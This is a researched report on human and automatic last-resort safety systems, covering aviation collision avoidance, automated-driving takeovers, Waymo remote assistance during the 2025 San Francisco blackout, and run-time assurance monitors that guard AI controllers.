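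The survey answers have problems too. Pilots described their training after the event, which may have changed how some remembered it. Others may not have known that they had done anything wrong, since a pilot who climbs too gently probably believes he complied. Blajev estimates from the survey that pilots failed to follow about 11% of advisories, whereas radar data suggest that nearly half of responses fell short. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they had seen the other aircraft, although the radar data gave little support for that explanation. It may have been the most common because pilots who decide against an advisory remember why, while those who respond weakly may not know that there is anything to explain.

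Airlines could settle the question by assigning pilots at random to announced or unannounced exercises and then checking flight recordings. Detecting a fall from 15% to 10% would require roughly 1,400 advisories. IATA estimates one advisory every 5,500 flight hours, so the trial would need about 7.5 million hours, which only a group of large airlines could supply within a year or two.

### The advisories that pilots don't practise

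The survey also asked which advisories pilots had practised. Blajev reports that 2,333 had practised an instruction to climb and 2,254 an instruction to descend. Only 1,579 had practised "level off", which accounted for 65% of the European advisories in the later radar study. This instruction was fairly new, and 2,309 pilots had practised the older one it replaced. Only 930 had practised a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Nobody reported practising a reversal, in which TCAS changes its instruction from climb to descend or vice versa. However, the published list of answers does not include reversals, so some pilots may have had no way to report them.

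Training that omits some types of advisory can leave pilots unprepared for them. On 14 October 2016, two turboprops approached each other near Sudbury, Ontario, and both crews received an advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) reports that one captain was instructed to maintain vertical speed but manoeuvred against the advisory. The aircraft passed within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. His airline's simulator syllabus covered only climbs, descents and their reversals, so he had probably never practised the instruction he received.

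The airline's procedures had also allowed the captain to choose a different manoeuvre. Neither crew told the controllers that they were responding to TCAS, and both airlines used wording for this message that differed from their own procedures. An exercise with the full range of advisories and someone playing the controller might have corrected these problems by showing instructors that the procedures were wrong, but more practice at climbing and descending would not have. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend simulator training that covers every type of advisory, which instructors can introduce at any point in the session. The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) also calls for training that clarifies the responsibilities of pilots and controllers.

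### Experiments on surprise

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when emergencies matched the versions they had practised. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms.

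The emergencies were stalls, wind shear near the ground and engine failures on take-off, which airline pilots rehearse throughout their careers. The pilots clearly knew the responses, but they had not learned to recognise an emergency that didn't look like the drill. However, the researchers changed both how the emergency looked and how predictable it was, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

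Dutch researchers later isolated the effect of surprise by presenting airline pilots with a stall both with and without warning. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Surprise by itself therefore seems to impair a pilot's response somewhat, even if the pilot has practised that emergency.

Another Dutch experiment tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them had little recent experience with. Each pilot practised handling engine and rudder failures for about 30 minutes. For ten of them, the researchers repeated the same failures in blocks and explained beforehand what would happen. The other ten practised the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side affected, and learned what had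 gone wrong only after their first attempt.

All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which the right engine gradually lost power, the left engine briefly faltered and the rudder stopped working properly. They had practised the individual failures but not the combination. Nine of the ten who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. If the training method made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one experiment in 180.

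In this aircraft, uneven thrust becomes harder to control as speed drops, so adding power on the good engine can make matters worse. The recordings show that when the aircraft slowed to the critical speed, the pilots with varied practice were using 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% in the predictable group. Three pilots in that group responded to a loss of control by adding more power. The pilots with varied practice seem to have done better because they understood the principle and could apply it to a new problem.

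Varied practice did not make the pilots better at handling surprises in general. The two groups did not differ significantly in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised. The experiment also tested pilots on the day they trained and changed several aspects of training at once, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or whether unpredictability mattered more than variety.

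Recent studies of how emergencies affect pilots don't replicate these findings on practice. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, tested 27 trainees in a single-engine simulator and 25 in a twin-engine one. Those in the single-engine simulator strayed further from their assigned course, altitude and speed after a sudden stall than after an instrument failure. Trainees also performed better in the more familiar aircraft, but the urgent emergency was different in each, so familiarity may not be the reason. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more startled reacted more slowly to sounds in a secondary task.

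Training crews to cope with being startled may help. The Flight Safety Foundation describes simulator research by a pilot named Gillen, in which crews who had received targeted training did equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude emergency. Gillen aimed to help crews manage the short period when they can't think clearly, not to eliminate the startle response. For TCAS, crews might practise a first action simple enough to perform while startled, such as disconnecting the autopilot and following the vertical speed on the display.

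### The Cirrus parachute

Light aircraft made by Cirrus carry a parachute big enough for the whole aircraft. The pilot pulls a handle in the cabin ceiling, and a rocket draws out the parachute. The rest is automatic, but somebody first has to decide to pull the handle, so the system depends heavily on training.

A pilot first used the Cirrus parachute in an emergency in October 2002, after an aileron came loose over Texas. Over the following years, pilots died in dozens of accidents without using it, even though some had plenty of height to do so. Flying schools teach pilots to bring a damaged aircraft down themselves. The Cirrus handbook warned that deployment would probably destroy the aircraft and might kill the people on board, and advised pilots to use it only if nothing else would protect them from serious injury. A pilot who took this literally might spend the last useful seconds looking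 for an alternative.

By 2011, the fatal accident rate for these aircraft was about 1.6 per 100,000 hours, above the general-aviation average of about 1.2. The owners' association began urging pilots to "pull early, pull often", and Cirrus gave the parachute a larger place in its own training. Instructors taught pilots to decide in advance what they would do at each height if the engine failed after take-off. Below about 500 feet, the pilot lands roughly straight ahead. Between 500 and 2,000 feet, the pilot pulls the parachute handle at once. Above 2,000 feet, the pilot has time to try something else first. Pilots say these heights aloud before take-off.

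The fatal accident rate fell to about 1.0 per 100,000 hours in 2013 and 0.42 in 2014, when there were three fatal accidents and 12 parachute deployments. Three accidents at that rate imply about 710,000 flight hours in 2014. At the old rate, that much flying would have led to about 11 fatal accidents, and a year with three or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 200 years. The improvement from 2013 to 2014 is less certain, because at the 2013 rate a year with three or fewer would occur by chance about once in 13 years.

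The campaign is a plausible reason for the decline, but so are other changes from the same period. Cirrus and independent instructors were improving other training, newer aircraft had better autopilots, and owners were gaining experience. Some of the 12 pilots might also have landed safely without the parachute, so the number of deployments may overstate the number of accidents prevented. A better test would compare fatal accidents in which the pilot had enough height to use the parachute with those in which nobody could have used it. If the campaign worked, the first kind should have fallen much more than the second. If both fell equally, better flying would be the more likely explanation.

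### What people learn about emergency autoland

Passengers have little to do in an emergency autoland, but they may never have sat at an aircraft's controls. They need to know where the button is, when to press it, and that they should then leave the controls alone. Once the system is on, screens and a recorded voice explain what it is doing, so passengers don't have to remember much from the preflight briefing.

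Pilots need to think in advance about the choice the Colorado crew faced between leaving everything to the system and taking over completely. They won't have much time to think about it once they are wearing oxygen masks and flying in cloud over mountains.

Owners can't practise freely in the air, because the system is only for emergencies. The aviation writer Tom Clements flew an autoland demonstrator in 2023, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, but few passengers will have that opportunity. To test whether a briefing is enough, researchers could brief passengers as usual, put them in a simulator six months later with a pilot who stops responding, and measure how long they take to press the button. They should also include a pilot who is merely busy, because passengers who press the button too readily cause false activations.

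### How quickly people forget

People forget some parts of an emergency response sooner than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

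A pilot will therefore probably remember how to pull the handle or press the button that activates a last-resort system, but may be slower to recognise when to do it. Refresher training that starts with "now pull the handle" leaves out practice in recognising that moment, which is the skill people are most likely to lose.

Hidden faults build up in idle equipment between proof tests, and forgetting can be treated in a similar way. Suppose that a person responds correctly every time just after practice, and that this chance halves over every period *h* without practice. If practice takes place every *T* years, the average chance of a correct response when an emergency comes is

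(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / (0.693 × *T*/*h*).

If skill has a half-life of one year, an invented figure, people retain on average 72% of it with yearly practice, 85% with six-monthly practice and 92% with quarterly practice. Moving from yearly to six-monthly practice adds more than moving from six-monthly to quarterly. The true half-life will depend on the task, and few organisations have measured it for rare emergencies.

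The best evidence on how often to practise comes from outside aviation. In a randomised trial of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, Anderson and colleagues (2019) had hospital staff practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups, in that order. The monthly group also practised more in total, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of amount. Resuscitation requires precise physical technique, and these intervals may not suit someone who only has to recognise an emergency and press a button. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that an annual course is enough.

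### When rehearsal does harm

Predictable drills can make people look better prepared than they are. All 18 Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study would have passed a test based on the familiar drills. In the Dutch experiment, the pilots given predictable practice identified failures faster during practice but did much worse in the surprise test. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance in practice would have chosen the less effective one.

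Drills can also teach people to expect a simpler problem than the real one. *Aviation Week*'s "Handling Surprises In The Real World" points out that simulator training for take-off emergencies mostly reinforces the decision to stop or go after an engine failure. A tyre bursting at high speed can cause sensations pilots have never experienced and make the decision harder. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warns that a surprised pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind. For a pilot who has drilled only engine failures, that may well be an engine procedure.

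Some rehearsals are physically dangerous. British accident investigators reviewed ten years of lifeboat accidents on merchant ships and counted 12 seafarers killed and 87 injured, all during drills or tests. Lifeboats are needed so rarely that even a small risk per drill adds up. Suppose a ship's crew practises launching a boat four times a year but needs one only once in 1,000 years. That makes 4,000 practice launches for every emergency. If practice raises the chance of a successful escape by 20 percentage points, and a launch accident kills as many people as a failed escape, the drills save lives on balance only if fewer than one launch in 20,000 ends in an accident. If an accident kills a tenth as many people, the limit is one in 2,000.

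The worst accident during a test of a backup occurred at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. They had disabled the emergency cooling system for the test, and a delay of several hours had left the test to a less prepared night shift. Reactor power then fell far below the planned level, but the operators went ahead. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw in the control rods caused the rods to increase the reaction at first in part of the core, and the reactor exploded.

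The test was reasonable, since the plant needed to know whether its backup power would work, but the staff should have stopped it when the reactor left the planned conditions. A rehearsal that removes real protection needs limits at which it must end. It also needs someone who has the authority to end it and isn't responsible for completing it.

### A preparation programme

The table sets out a programme for pilots, plant operators and others who work with a last-resort controller. Evidence for the individual steps varies widely, and nobody has tested the whole programme.

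| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before first use, teach when the system acts, when it stays off and how to tell which state it is in. | Accidents show the danger of not knowing, but there is no trial of the teaching. |
| Demonstrate a normal activation and a lock-out, in a simulator if the real manoeuvre is risky. | Test pilots credit experience with building trust. Demonstrating lock-outs is untested. |
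| Where a person triggers the system, set clear limits in advance and have the person say them aloud. | Cirrus deaths fell after such training, though other changes may have contributed. |
| Practise every kind of activation, including reversals and false activations with the other alarms they would cause. | The Sudbury incident and the 737 MAX crashes support this, but there is no trial. |
| Vary the drills and don't announce them. | One experiment with 20 pilots found a large benefit on the same day, and the TCAS survey points the same way. |
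| Include controllers, maintenance staff or anyone else whose actions could conflict with the system. | Überlingen and Sudbury exposed such conflicts, but there is no trial. |
| Hold short refreshers every three to six months at first, then adjust the interval. | The resuscitation trial supports frequent practice, but the right interval for other tasks is unknown. |
| Before any drill on real equipment, restore or replace the protection it removes and agree when to stop. | Lifeboat accidents and Chernobyl show the need. |

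To adjust the interval between sessions, instructors should record each person's first attempt at an unannounced drill, before any coaching. Most people will do well by the third attempt, but in a real emergency they will get only one. If first-attempt results worsen from one session to the next, the interval is too long. If nearly everyone still succeeds after six months, instructors can spend the time on less familiar emergencies.

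## Can a person be the last resort when automation fails?

Regular practice is hardest to arrange when a person backs up a machine, because good automation leaves that person almost nothing to do. Such people include drivers of self-steering cars and operators who watch automated plants. How much safety they add depends on how quickly they must act and how the automation has affected their skill and attention.

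### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators whatever they don't know how to automate, which tends to include the rare and difficult cases. Those cases take more skill than routine operation, but the operators now get less practice.

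An operator's manual skills decline first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. After months of watching a machine do the job, a former expert may control like a beginner, and it is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people gain it by running the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would not have.

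Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Asking operators to watch closely doesn't solve this. Vigilance experiments have shown that when almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When the controller can no longer compensate, the operator takes over a process that is already far from normal.

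Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and did not measure how often people fail to take over. Later tests of Boeing 747 pilots suggest that manual skills last somewhat better than the paper implies, and that diagnosis and decision-making are weaker. But the paper's central advice, to match the fallback to the time available, is still sound. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and respond. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process at all if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

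### Drivers who must be ready to take over

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car needs no human driver within its approved area and conditions.

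Level 3 automation depends on how quickly people can return to driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators, and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 90 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs another 69 metres to stop, for a total of about 160 metres.

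Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age made no consistent difference. The effect of earlier experience matters for real cars, because drivers in their first emergency won't have practiced a few minutes before.

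The average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Two of the researchers caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) that they had combined the averages of whole groups, so individuals could have been much slower. At 120 km/h, a driver who needs ten seconds to respond travels 333 metres before doing anything. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were under no pressure to hurry took from about 2 to 26 seconds to take over. The average and the spread tend to rise together, so a distraction that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones even more.

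Drivers who take over quickly may still drive poorly. In their review of take-over research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang and colleagues (2025) cite the 2019 analysis for the finding that drivers with a longer *time budget* (the time available to resume control) generally take longer to respond but perform better. A fast take-over can therefore mean that a driver had no time to look around first. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at motorway speed.

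A carmaker can give drivers more time to take over only when the car recognises the problem early. It can do this as it nears a motorway exit or the end of an approved road, but hardly when a lorry sheds its load just ahead. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping give the driver at least ten seconds after a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. They also require the car to brake or steer without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent, which is the division of labour Bainbridge's advice implies.

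### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV. An employee sat at the wheel with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds:

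1. At 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 44 mph, the radar detected the woman. The software classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
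3. At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator.
4. At 0.2 seconds, an alarm sounded and the software started a plan to slow the car gently.
5. At 0.02 seconds, the operator took the steering wheel. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber added the one-second delay to prevent false activations. It gave the software time to check, and Uber relied on the operator to act in the meantime. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had braked at the software's normal limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency. This ignores the time that brakes need to build up force,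 so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher.

The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of working with automation that seldom needs intervention, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a familiar route. Uber had recently gone from two people in each test car to one.

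The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber worried that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the board agreed that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection.

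Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and held back its own software's braking, which left an inattentive operator as the only safeguard in the last second. It could have had the operator back up the software and the Volvo's system back up both. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving and let its own software reduce the force of a collision by braking as hard as its limit allowed.

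### Remote help for driverless cars

Operators of driverless taxis have moved the human fallback from the car to an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the largest American service does this. In uncertain situations, the software sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at what is happening and gives advice. The software can reject the advice, and it keeps control of the steering and brakes. The agents don't monitor cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

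Agents work only when a request arrives, so they avoid the boredom of watching a machine that hardly ever fails. But an agent sees each situation for the first time and, like the operators in Bainbridge's plants, has to judge it on limited information. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, this human safeguard made a Waymo car less safe. The car had correctly stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

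It is hard to know how typical this is. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case puts that in doubt. The report is openly critical of the industry, and we can't calculate an error rate from one wrong answer without knowing the number of requests.

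### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases the software first asked a human agent for confirmation, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was smaller.

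In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Problems were minor for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told cars to park or return to their depots.

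The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to move the others. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not every stop came from waiting for an agent. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars, because at most 829 robotaxis were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage almost exactly.

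The authority reports that at least three cars also hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge of requests from its cars for the hotline delays as well. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the people helping the cars and the people who were supposed to help when a car got in the way.

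### Why a staff sized for the average falls behind

A small staff can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times. In an invented example, 20 agents serve 800 cars, a ratio close to Waymo's, and each car needs a one-minute answer about every two hours. About seven requests arrive per minute, and the agents can answer 20, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose that the lights go out and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so once a queue has formed, it takes them 40 minutes to get round all 800 cars. Each car drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 30. In general, with *N* cars, *c* agents, an answer time of *s* and a driving time *D* between requests, each request stops a car for about

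*N* × *s* / *c* − *D*,

as long as the agents are overloaded. In the example, about 600 cars are stationary at any moment. Real conditions could be worse, because stationary cars block other traffic, which may lead to new requests. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if agents deal with each car separately.

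To keep waiting times short, the company would need more than 70 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could instead change the software so that cars request help at only one dark signal in ten. Requests would then fall to about eight per minute, and the original 20 agents could answer them easily.

Waymo mainly took the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a company director as saying that cars there no longer need to contact an agent at dark traffic lights. An internal alert also warns staff when requests suddenly increase. This should prevent a repeat of the same problem, and it makes sense because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. It won't necessarily help with a different shared cause, such as an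 earthquake that damages roads or a faulty software update. The cars may then really need human judgement, all at the same time.

Regulators have dealt mostly with the effects on emergency services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions start on 1 July 2026. The 30-second limit doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves, but a company that lets hundreds of cars queue for help will probably struggle to meet the limit.

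### Stopping without human help

A machine that can make itself safe doesn't need a person to respond in time. In automated driving, the *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it can't continue its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. Pulling off the road is usually the best option. Several of the companies in the senator's investigation said their cars do this if they lose contact with remote agents. Level 3 cars can also stop if the driver doesn't respond, although some can stop only in their own lane.

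Stopping works well in a car park but is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, where other drivers may not expect a stationary car. It is also dangerous on a railway crossing, in a tunnel filling with smoke, or on the only road out of a wildfire. In San Francisco, passengers in stopped cars were probably safe enough, but the cars endangered people waiting for the ambulance. A design that considers only the car's risk of collision will miss this kind of harm.

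Even the move to a safe place can injure someone. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor bump, but here the car should have stayed where it was until someone checked underneath it.

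Stopping safely therefore requires a choice of places to stop and some information about what has gone wrong. A car with failing sensors may have to stop in its lane while it can still detect the traffic around it. A car that has only lost its link to an agent can usually drive on to a quieter street. Aircraft can't stop in the air, and the nearest equivalent, emergency autoland, still needs a runway.

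### How much credit to give a person

In layer of protection analysis, the method for counting safeguards described earlier, process engineers usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. The method's standard guidebook, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety published in 2001, allows a failure rate of about one in 100 in the most favourable case, where the operator has roughly 40 minutes to respond.

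Even the one-in-ten figure applies only if the alarm is independent, like any protection layer, and someone is always there to notice it. The alarm should call for one clear action that the operator has practised, can physically carry out and can finish in time. If the operator first has to work out which of 50 alarms matters, or the same fault has disabled the valve he needs to close, the analyst shouldn't count the response at all.

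The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator, shows how strongly such estimates depend on time. It gives these basic values for the chance that a control-room team fails to diagnose an abnormal event:

| Time available | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

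The values rest largely on expert judgement, and they don't apply directly to drivers, who can often see a danger and brake within a few seconds. But they are consistent with Bainbridge's distinction between failures that leave minutes to think and failures that leave seconds. A plant operator with half an hour and a clear alarm can be a good last resort. A level 3 driver with ten seconds' notice has to understand an unfamiliar situation in that time, which is too short for any diagnosis according to the handbook.

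Even if a driver failed to take over only one time in ten, the automation would have to meet a demanding standard. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving. To match that record if each failure to take over killed someone, emergencies requiring a takeover could occur no more than once every eight million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would face one about every 670 years, and so would almost certainly have no experience of a real emergency when one came.

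## What changes when the controller or its backup is an AI?

When a person can't take over in time, the backup has to be automatic. The controller it protects is increasingly an AI, which learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error. Engineers did not write the rules it follows, so they can't find mistakes by reading through them. This problem is manageable when a simple, checked program guards the AI, but much harder when the AI is itself the backup.

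### A simple backup for a learned controller

Run time assurance seems ideal for guarding an AI, because its proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how one such system, Guardrails, performed in flights over California in September 2024 on VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flying.

Guardrails uses *control barrier functions*, which are positive where the aircraft is within its limits, zero at a limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, the function *h* can be the height above that altitude. But, as with the car approaching a wall, the current value of *h* doesn't show whether the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limit. Guardrails therefore keeps simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It takes the lowest value that *h* would reach during the turn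 as the margin, *m*, provided the aircraft could complete the turn.

A simple switch would leave the pilot in full control until *m* reached zero and then hand everything to the backup. Guardrails mixes the two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

where λ = e^(−*sm*) and the constant *s* sets how late and how sharply the backup comes in. With a large margin, λ is almost zero and the pilot notices nothing. With no margin left, λ is one and the backup has full control. Suppose that the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second while the backup would roll away from it at 20. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at only 10 degrees per second. When λ reaches two thirds, the commands cancel out.

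The test team ran 14 tests over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the limits were an imaginary floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them when the pilot pushed against both, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another, the aircraft flew straight at an imaginary fence. Guardrails turned it parallel to the fence and held it there while the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll through. The last tests combined the fence with limits on altitude and g-force, and one of them lasted ten minutes.

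The paper reports success in all 14 tests. By the formula for clean demands, 14 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 19%, and the tests were hardly independent, since they used the same aircraft in the same fortnight. The g-force also briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, and the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between pilot and backup. A sharper blend would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. The lead author runs a company that develops this technology, though the paper reports these flaws openly.

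A human flew all these tests, although an AI can also fly VISTA and the mathematics applies to both. A pilot who deliberately attacks the limits provides a demanding test. But a neural network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick, and may find combinations that no pilot would try, so the flights are only indirect evidence about a guarded AI.

### What the guarantee assumes

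The guarantee needs correct sensing, a valid model of the machine and a recovery that is still possible when the backup takes over.

A small sensing error can make the monitor fail. In the earlier example, a car 25 metres from a wall had a highest safe speed of 20 metres per second. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance by 10%, the monitor uses 27.5 metres and allows almost 21 metres per second. At that speed, the car hits the wall at about 23 km/h even if it brakes as hard as it can. Sensing is especially likely to fail when the guarded controller is an AI, because the monitor may get its information about the road from the same neural network as the controller. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will treat the road as empty and let every command through.

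The VISTA tests relied on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, an aircraft flying straight at a fence needs about 2.4 kilometres and 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a tailwind of 20 metres per second would carry it about 370 metres further than such a model predicts. The model also simplified how the controls respond, which caused the overshoots in g-force.

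Even with perfect sensors and a perfect model, the guarantee covers only the limits somebody has specified. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The paper suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A learned controller makes such omissions more serious, because it may learn to do things its designers never thought to forbid.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

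A self-driving car can avoid every collision and still fail to do its job. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach a goal on limited fuel. They then corrupted the high-level commands, so that a car might, for example, skip a checkpoint.

The monitor predicts several steps ahead before it accepts a command. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or the edge of the road, or could no longer complete the mission. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. In 108 simulated runs, this raised the success rate from 44% to 73%.

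Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, because they had no information about checkpoints or fuel. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission detected 41% of the faults and called on the fallback about 30 times per run, but the success rate stayed at 44% because it usually detected faults too late to correct them. Checking one step ahead raised the success rate to 52%, and checking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. Checking further ahead made almost no difference.

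In most of these runs, the commands came from ordinary rules, but Tsai and Hariri also ran a small trial with a neural network that had learned highway driving. It completed 28% of its 36 runs alone, 25% with a conventional safety backup and 75% with the mission monitor. The gain from 28% to 75% is far too large to be chance, but the researchers designed both the faults and the monitor meant to catch them, and real faults may be harder to foresee.

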